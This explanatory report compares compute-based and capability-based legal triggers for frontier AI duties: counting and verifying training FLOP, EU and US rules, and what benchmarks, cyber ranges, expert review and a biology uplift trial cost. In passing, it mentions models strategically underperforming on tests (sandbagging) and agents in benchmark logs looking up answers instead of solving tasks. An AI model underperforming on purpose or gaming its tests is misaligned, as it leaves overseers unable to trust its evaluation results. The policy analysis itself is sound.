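# Screening cost of compute-based and capability-based triggers for frontier AI obligations

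## What a trigger decides and what it costs to apply

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write software, answer questions in biology and law, and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Governments in the United States and Europe have passed or proposed rules that give developers of these models extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and guarding the model against theft. Almost all AI models are too weak or too narrow to warrant these duties, so each rule needs a legal test, called a trigger, to pick out the few that do. A model that meets the trigger is called a covered model, and its developer must carry out the duties.

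To decide whether a law covers a new language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text and then produces text of its own), a regulator could ask how much computation the training took or what the model can do. A compute trigger covers a model if its training computation passes a set number, called the compute line. A capability trigger covers a model once tests show that it can do specified things or reaches a specified score. The developer can find the amount of computation in its own records at almost no cost, but assessing abilities takes substantial testing, and the testers may still get it wrong.

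### How much compute, and what can it do?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI training chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, would take about 53,000 of these chips one week, or 5,300 chips ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

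FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make the chip's rating the car's speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Their estimate uses a 2024 rental price that they call rather optimistic, and it leaves out staff and any computing beyond the main training run.

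Regulators care about training compute because of scaling laws, the observed relationship between compute and a model's loss (a technical measure of the error in its predictions). Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute rises. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, meaning the ability to complete real tasks, but less smoothly. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Greater capabilities in turn tend to bring greater risk, depending on who gets hold of the model and how well society can defend itself. Because these links are all loose, Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. Better algorithms loosen the connection further, since the same compute produces a stronger model over time. Effective compute attempts to correct for this by adjusting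 training compute for better algorithms, so that it tracks performance.

Finding out what a particular model can do requires testing it. The cheaper method is a benchmark, a standardised set of questions or tasks. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. A benchmark basket is a fixed set of automated benchmarks whose scores are combined into one number. The more expensive method is a capability review, an in-depth evaluation of one model. The model may work through long tasks as an agent, acting on a computer by itself. Experts may probe it in their own field, which is called red-teaming, or volunteers may attempt a task with and without its help.

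Whichever way they choose, the testers have to do some elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance before concluding that it lacks a capability. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the answers a great deal, and modest extra training after the main run can unlock abilities that the raw model did not show. A model that breaks into a test network has therefore shown that it can, but a failure may only reflect poor testing. Developers can also aim for a low score, and a model might strategically underperform on its own (researchers call both sandbagging). Heim and Koessler add that the easiest tests to run may also be the easiest to game, which would make them a weaker basis for a trigger.

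### Who pays for what

People who argue about triggers often conflate costs that fall on different parties. Screening cost is the money, staff time and delay it takes to find out whether the law covers a model, before anyone performs a duty. Compliance cost is what the developer spends to perform the duties, and enforcement cost is what the regulator spends to check that developers performed them.

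Who does the screening depends on the trigger. With a compute trigger, the developer counts the compute and the regulator at most checks the count. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies that rent out the chips can confirm usage without seeing the model's design or training data. With a capability trigger, either the developer or the regulator may run the tests, and a regulator who doubts the developer's results may have to repeat them.

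The most important confusion concerns evaluations, which can be either a compliance cost or a screening cost. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP to evaluate it. That is a compliance cost, and it doesn't arise for models the Act does not cover. If the same evaluation is part of the trigger, it becomes a screening cost, which somebody has to pay for every model that might qualify, including those that turn out to be harmless. That serious evaluations are slow and expensive is therefore a strong objection to a capability trigger, but a weak one to a duty to evaluate models that a cheaper test has already picked out. Two-stage screening limits this cost by applying a cheap test to every model and a capability review only to those it flags.

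The government can also bear the screening cost. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, and if it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The screening delay is the wait for the NSA's determination, on which the order sets no limit, and it excludes the 30-day access period because that is a voluntary duty that follows from coverage.

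The order also gives no cost estimate for the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves open what resources the benchmarking will get. Secrecy adds to developers' costs. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised its testing framework by the beginning of August but had still not released it by September, so a company has to ask about its model because it cannot check it against a published standard. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, much as export-control rules have long published bit lengths for encryption. That would bring the screening cost close to zero for most developers, since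 a company well below the published threshold would need no further screening.

### Wrongly covered and missed models

A trigger can produce false positives, which are models that meet it without posing the risk the law targets, and false negatives, which pose the risk but do not meet it. With a false positive, the developer pays for compliance and the regulator pays for enforcement, with no gain in safety. A false negative costs neither of them anything at first, but it leaves the public exposed to the risk.

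Precision is the share of covered models that pose the risk the trigger targets. Suppose a hypothetical compute line covers 20 models and 5 of them pose the risk, so precision is 25%. If two more dangerous models sit below the line, precision is still 25%, because the calculation leaves out missed models. A precision figure is therefore not worth much without the number of missed models. Raising the line until it covers only 8 models, 4 of them dangerous, doubles precision to 50% but increases the number of missed models from two to three. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed model is compared with an unnecessary review.

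The number of models above a compute threshold can change quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of writing. In the paper's view, general-purpose models below the frontier have not yet posed extreme risks, so a general threshold at 10^23 would have had very low precision, and every extra model covered would have meant more work for both the regulator and the developer.

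MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, illustrates the opposite error. Researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and in under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. Specialised tools can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them. Whether MegaSyn counts as a missed model depends on what the law is for. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) deliberately leaves narrow models out of its proposal, on the view that more targeted laws suit them better. It also concedes that nobody has settled where "sufficiently dangerous" begins, even for general models. Any real precision figure is therefore an estimate that depends on someone's judgement of where that line falls.

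### Why the answer has to come early

A trigger has to be assessed before its duties fall due, and some fall due before or during training. The 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of planned as well as ongoing training runs. Protection against theft has to be in place during training, because a partly trained model can also be stolen.

Compute suits this timetable. A developer can estimate it beforehand from the model's design and the amount of training data, and has good reason to do so carefully when a run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A capability evaluation can't be run until there is a model to test. Researchers have tried forecasting capabilities, but Heim and Koessler consider the forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagree so widely. Anderljung and colleagues faced the same difficulty, so they defined frontier models as those that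 *could* have dangerous capabilities. A definition limited to models that *do* have them would not work for duties that apply before anyone knows whether a model does.

This advantage shrinks if the duties start late. The access window in Executive Order 14409 opens shortly before release, when the model is finished or nearly finished, so a capability test can be run in time. Such a test would come too late for a law that required security measures during training.

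### Triggers and safeguard thresholds

Companies' own safety policies also contain lines that a model may cross. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all came to define capability thresholds, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe as predefined capabilities at which a developer needs additional safety measures, up to and including a pause. A threshold of this kind settles what safeguards a model needs. A trigger only opens the scrutiny. (The vocabulary is treacherous here: Koessler and colleagues themselves call capability thresholds a "key trigger" for safety measures.)

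A model can far exceed a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and still fall below every capability threshold in its developer's policy. The law covers it, the developer tests it and reports, and the tests show that it needs no special safeguards. This is a problem only if the review cost more than the reassurance was worth.

A trigger can tolerate more error than a safeguard threshold. If a trigger wrongly catches a model, the result is an unnecessary review. If a safeguard threshold wrongly catches one, a harmless product may stay off the market, and if it misses one, a dangerous product is released unprotected. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is to attach cheaper and less definitive requirements to cruder proxies. They would therefore not let compute alone settle which safeguards a model finally needs, but they do allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, such as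 tighter security, if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. A rebuttable presumption, which the EU uses, has a similar effect by treating a model as covered until its provider shows otherwise.

### From the 2023 proposal to the SB 1047 veto

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and perhaps licensing for frontier models. They suggested a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify these models, but acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU adopted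 its AI Act in June 2024, with a threshold of 10^25. California's legislature then passed Senate Bill 1047, also with a threshold of 10^26, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) described the key question as whether to base the threshold on the cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of them. He objected that focusing on only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His alternative is less clear. The factors he listed (high-risk environments, critical decisions, sensitive data) describe how people use a system, and a capability test would not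 measure them any better than a compute count does. He also did not say who would evaluate the risks of every model, or at what cost. A compute trigger is attractive largely because it avoids the need for those evaluations.

Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a later California statute in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act from January 2027, and annual audits in Illinois from 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release, so the test for "advanced" would determine which developers need a licence.

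## Counting and verifying training compute

A developer can calculate its training compute from the chips it used or from the model it built. The two methods draw on different records, so one can serve as a check on the other. For an ordinary training run, both are simple and give nearly the same answer. The difficulties come from everything developers now do to a model outside the main run.

### Two ways to count one run

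The hardware method multiplies four numbers: how many chips the developer used, how many seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips actually achieved. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, put it at 20% to 60% for language models. (They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Lennart Heim is an author of both this report and the 2024 paper with Koessler, which has nearly the same title.)

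Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 35%. The total is

10,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The parameter method ignores the chips. It needs the number of parameters, which are the numerical values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments the model trains on. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. If the model in this run has 400 billion parameters and trains on 12 trillion tokens, the total is

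6 × 400 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results differ by about 6%. Both are nearly three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US order. The run would pass the EU threshold after about 33 days, and reaching 10^26 within the same 90 days would take roughly 37,000 chips. A bad guess at utilisation wouldn't change the outcome, since the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 at 20% and 4.7 × 10^25 at 60%, both between the two thresholds.

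The short formula assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, training it on the same text would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU line. The formula also leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. This omission made little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. According to Erben and colleagues, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

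In the hardware method, a developer who takes the wrong speed from the chip's data sheet gets a total that is wrong by a factor of two, because a chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

How well do the methods agree on real models? Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite an earlier finding that the gap is at most a factor of two, which is hard to square with so wide a spread. Their remedy is to require both estimates and take the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. With a gap of 1.4, that leaves each estimate within about 18% of the reported figure. (An annex to their report recommends the harmonic mean instead. It is always slightly lower, by about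 6% when the estimates are a factor of two apart.)

### What the check costs and how exact it must be

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to use either method, or any other, as long as in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A reported 2.7 × 10^25 could therefore mean anything between about 1.9 and 3.5 × 10^25, but the margin matters only near a threshold. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24, just short of the EU threshold, could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. Deliberately underreporting would still be a breach, but a regulator would struggle to prove intent.

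The 30% margin is also stricter than it looks for a developer that uses only one method. If the two methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4, a developer that reports the lower estimate will have an estimate outside the margin whenever the higher one is right.

Any company that spends millions on chips already tracks their use, so most of the work is paperwork. The European Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and to report the total to two significant figures. Erben and colleagues warn that companies' internal estimates may be less formal than this. They also advise regulators to accept averages for a whole cluster instead of logs for each chip, because at 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. Suppose an engineer and a lawyer each spend two weeks on the documentation at $5,000 a week. Their work would cost $20,000,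 or about 0.05% of the roughly $39 million needed to rent the chips in the worked example, at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for an H100.

A regulator can check an open model just as easily. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight small models to choose a lower threshold for separating general-purpose models from others. One was an image generator whose published description gave 200,000 chip-hours. The Commission multiplied this by the chip's speed, assumed 50% utilisation, and got about 10^23 FLOP.

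The number of notifications could matter more to a regulator than the work each one requires. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 2,007. A couple of officials could handle 25 notifications, but 2,007 would take about nine person-years at one day each, not counting any model evaluations.

### When the number becomes known

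Developers learn their training compute gradually. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer knows roughly how much compute it could use three to twelve months before training. One to three months before, it has an approximate parameter count and amount of data, which is enough for a first estimate by the parameter method. It then runs small experiments to test how the design scales. Between a few days and two weeks before the start, the developer commits the chips, and Erben and colleagues think it can reasonably claim to know the total from that point. It knows the total for certain only when training ends, typically two to six months later. Their summary recommends an earlier first notice, three to four weeks before training starts.

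The European Commission expects an estimate of training compute before the main run starts, because developers allocate their compute before then. A developer whose estimate falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold must keep tracking the total. The Commission treats any later work the developer does on the model, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model could therefore be released below the threshold and cross it months later through further training, even if no one made a mistake.

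That is awkward for companies that update a model continuously and so have no final run to commit to. Erben and colleagues suggest that these companies give notice when they commit to a training programme they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

### Pre-training only, and what reasoning models changed

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main run in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then do post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and on feedback about the model's answers. Heim and Koessler saw no empirical basis for counting post-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training. Post-training compute was also small, usually about 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model that used about 200%. Developers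 also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at other companies, so recounting each time would have been a large burden and provided little information.

By their account, post-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. But it uses so little compute that it barely shows up in a compute total, so they preferred to allow for it when setting the threshold.

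Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have undermined the claim that post-training compute is small. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a procedure scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for post-training, according to Erben and colleagues, who admit they would probably not have anticipated this a year earlier. Heim had by then adopted a different rule in the 2025 report, which counts all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters.

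So far the change has had little effect on the count. If the 2.9 × 10^25 in the worked example covered only pre-training and post-training took 20% of the total, the full figure would be 3.6 × 10^25, still on the same side of both thresholds. The omission is smaller than the error the Commission already accepts. If post-training grew to half of the total, a rule that counted only pre-training would miss half the compute. R1 is a single model from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about models trained since.

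Reinforcement learning also complicates the parameter method, which counts the tokens a model trains on but not the compute used to generate them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move by searching through possible continuations, and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The hardware method would have counted both steps if they ran on chips the developer controlled, but it could not have separated them.

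Some techniques use negligible compute. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 to train the underlying model.

### What else belongs in the count

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, published the first open guidance on counting training compute. It recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded training branches and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. Erben and colleagues mostly agree and add a test for doubtful cases, under which computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. This test includes self-play but excludes generating a data set that any developer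 could reuse.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, regard the Forum's exclusions as loopholes. They think a developer should count all the resources it uses on a project, including those used for data preparation, failed branches and models trained only to help train the final one. They would exempt resources that others have released for free, and work done only to reduce risks to society.

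The European Commission takes a position between these. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions.

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out if only the staff learned from them | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count, unless the data is public | Count |
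| Training the larger model used in distillation | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless others released it for free |
| Training models whose weights go into the final one | Depends on how the developer combines them | Count | Count, unless others released them for free |

Synthetic data is text or other material that one model generates and another trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, but developers often discard most of what they generate. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and it requires the developer to count the compute for all 100. At that rate, if the two models are the same size, generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as training on it. If one trillion of the 12 trillion tokens in the worked example were synthetic,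 generating them at that rate would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 3.7 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would exclude that compute because the data is reusable and hard to tell from human writing, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's own recital lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

A developer could also use the Commission's exemption for public data to avoid counting its synthetic data, by publishing it. Casper and colleagues saw the same danger with open models, and suggest that a developer should still have to count anything it released itself shortly before the project began, for example within the previous six months.

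Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, causes a much larger disagreement. Suppose a teacher was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its student with 5 × 10^24. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues would leave out the teacher's training, which keeps the student under 10^25 unless the teacher's outputs take a great deal of compute to produce. Casper and colleagues would include it, which puts the student above 10^26. The two totals differ by a factor of about 40, far more than any error in estimating chips or tokens. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as support. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, but by their account V3 learned from a stronger model whose training was not included in that figure.

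A count that leaves out the teacher model's training compute can give a capable student model a low total. But including the teacher's compute would put a tiny model built for a phone over the threshold if it had learned from a very large one, however weak the small model was. Neither total is a good guide to what the student can do, which is a reason to assess its capabilities directly.

Combining existing models raises a similar question. A developer might build a mixture-of-experts model out of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25, because combining the models need not create new abilities. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, but they have seen no evidence of it. If a developer instead averages the weights of models that share a common base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once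 and add each model's separate training compute. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the weights that go into the final model, so the ten-model example would total 10^26.

The proposals also differ on whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues want to exempt it so that developers are not penalised for reducing risks, provided they justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting training methods for having a safety purpose, since it is often hard to tell whether a method improves safety or capabilities, and some do both. The Commission avoids much of this problem by not counting compute for evaluations and red-teaming, which do not improve the model.

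Part of the disagreement is about how much work the counting takes. A full project count requires deciding which of a company's research belongs to which model, and Casper and colleagues accept that some of this will remain ambiguous. To spare developers this work, Erben and colleagues would let them skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. But R1's post-training took about 20%, so a slightly smaller stage of the same kind could escape detailed tracking even though it gave the model its most important new ability.

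*Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that under the EU guidelines a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2025), adds that the new provider has to meet only the obligations relevant to its modification. For the model in the worked example, the limit would be a little under 10^25 FLOP. If post-training takes 20% of a model's total compute, it amounts to 25% of the compute that came before it. A company that added a reasoning stage of R1's proportions to another company's model would therefore stay below the one-third threshold, although the guidelines treat that threshold as indicative.

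### Checking a declared figure

A regulator's cheapest check is to compare a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and would also follow up figures that conflict with other information from the developer. Some tolerance is unavoidable because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a tenfold tolerance is as large as the gap between the EU and US thresholds. A dishonest developer can also make the two estimates match, because it supplies the inputs for both.

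Energy use offers a partly independent check on reported compute. If the 10,000 chips in the worked example drew 700 watts each, they would have used about 15 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, not counting cooling. A developer that claimed a third of the compute would have to explain the rest of the electricity. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

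Cloud companies' billing records provide better evidence. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on its training compute. The check is weaker if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group, or if the developer spreads its training across several providers. The EU also faces a legal obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to support their own figures.

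When a developer buys a service, such as data generated by a rival's closed model, neither it nor its cloud company may be able to tell how much compute the service used. Casper and colleagues would let the developer make a reasonable estimate. They also recommend a separate cost threshold, since the developer will at least have an invoice.

A regulator can also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But an honest developer that used a better algorithm or distillation would look just as suspicious. Staff who know the real figure could report a false declaration, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to them.

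### Finding runs that nobody declared

If a developer doesn't declare a training run, the regulator has no figure to check and has to look for the chips instead. Cloud companies could identify any customer that rents more than a set amount of compute, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. President Biden's 2023 order included a basic version of this, requiring US cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models.

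A regulator could also keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners. Some owners announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100 chips, and chip sellers could report large sales. Erben and colleagues mention satellite images and energy tracking as a last resort for companies under suspicion.

The 2023 order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days, so the cut-off suited the order's own compute threshold. It would be too high for the EU, whose threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The 10,000-chip cluster in the worked example has a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, a tenth of the reporting level, and passes the EU threshold in the same 33 days. A map of clusters for the EU's purposes would have to include much smaller ones, of which there are many more.

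Some researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for regulators to inspect, which could expose false reports and undeclared training runs. The technology does not exist yet, and using it would require cooperation among governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

### What outsiders can see

So far, this section has assumed that whoever counts the compute has access to the developer's records, but the public usually doesn't. Erben and colleagues described reporting training compute as unusual in 2025, and said that among the makers of reasoning models only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. For GPT-4, they had to rely on a report by outside analysts that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips.

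The EU's rules do little to help outsiders verify the training compute of the closed models of 2026, because developers give their figures to the regulator, and the European Commission has undertaken to protect trade secrets and confidential business information in what it collects. Unless a developer volunteers the number, an outside researcher checking whether a closed model has passed 10^26 FLOP still has to guess the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation. Utilisation alone ranges from 20% to 60%, so the guess can be off by a factor of three even before accounting for reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

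## What a full capability review costs

Documenting training compute cost about $20,000 in the worked example. A capability review has no standard price. Running a model through several sets of automated agent tasks can cost less than $20,000, while a laboratory trial with volunteers takes most of a year and probably costs several hundred thousand dollars. Developers and testers publish few of their costs, so many of the available figures come from academic benchmarks.

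### Agent tasks

Agent tasks take many steps, such as reading files, running commands and correcting mistakes. Software called a scaffold carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Developers charge for model access by the token, and one attempt at a task often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later version of the same data, reports a median cost of about $800 for testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks. The average must be higher, because 242 runs cost about $46,000, or about $1,500 for every eight. A few expensive models probably explain the gap, and the models a regulator worries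 about are likely to be among them.

Some benchmarks cost far more than others. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, but a version with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, costs over $300 in model access and about $360 in chip time. A dozen benchmarks at $300 to $2,200 each would cost about $4,000 to $26,000, roughly the cost of documenting training compute.

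A review also takes staff time. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more. They cut the running time to hours by writing software that spread the work over hundreds of rented machines. They still had to discard some results they had paid for, because they noticed only after the runs that a faulty scaffold had leaked material from the customer-service test to the agent in advance. In other logs, they found agents looking up the answers online instead of solving the task. Testers need to read the logs to catch either problem.

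### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one of them, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model finished the attack three times and completed an average of 22 steps.

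AISI doesn't report what this cost, but the token allowance gives a rough estimate. Kapoor and colleagues list a price of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier Anthropic model. At that price, an attempt using all 100 million tokens would cost $1,500, and ten would cost $15,000. The real figure could be lower, since providers usually discount text that a model rereads, or higher, since output tokens cost more than input tokens.

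Smaller cyber tests cost far less. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran short contests in which pairs of AI teams attacked and defended machines, at an average cost of about $8 per contest for both teams combined. But these contests don't test whether a model can sustain a long attack across a network. AISI's own ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

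### Expert time

A capability review uses people as red-teamers, as graders and as a baseline for comparison. Few prices for red-teaming are published, so prices for grading and human baselines are the best available guide to what this labor costs.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, pays professionals, with bonuses, to attempt its software tasks so it can measure how long each one takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 286 successes in about 460 attempts. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher said the organization had spent over $150,000 on these timings, excluding the tasks themselves and the infrastructure. If that sum paid for those attempts, each successful timing cost about $520.

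Specialists cost more because they need time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can choose good experiments, recruited 24 researchers and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started their task, or 96 to 384 hours in total. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research, assumes that an expert needs 12 hours to grade one attempt at a paper. At its hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, each attempt costs $1,200 to grade. At the same rate, ten red-teamers working a 40-hour week would cost $40,000.

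Testers can reuse METR's timings for each new model, but they have to redo the grading and red-teaming. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives the example of First Proof, a mathematics test in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 answers from four AI systems. Two or three referees read each answer, so each system needed roughly 20 to 30 reviews, and a fifth system would need about as many again.

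### A trial with 153 novices

Lawmakers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The most direct test is to give the model to some untrained people, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups do in a laboratory. Researchers call the difference between their results uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five tasks that together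 resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

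So few participants succeeded that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed, so they calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from the observed 6.6% would take about 350 people per group, or 700 in all.

The last session took place on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Designing the study and recruiting the volunteers had taken more time before that. Two stronger models came out during the trial, and by publication the developers had replaced most of the models the volunteers had used. The laboratory phase alone lasted almost twice as long as the 30 days of early access that developers can offer under Executive Order 14409.

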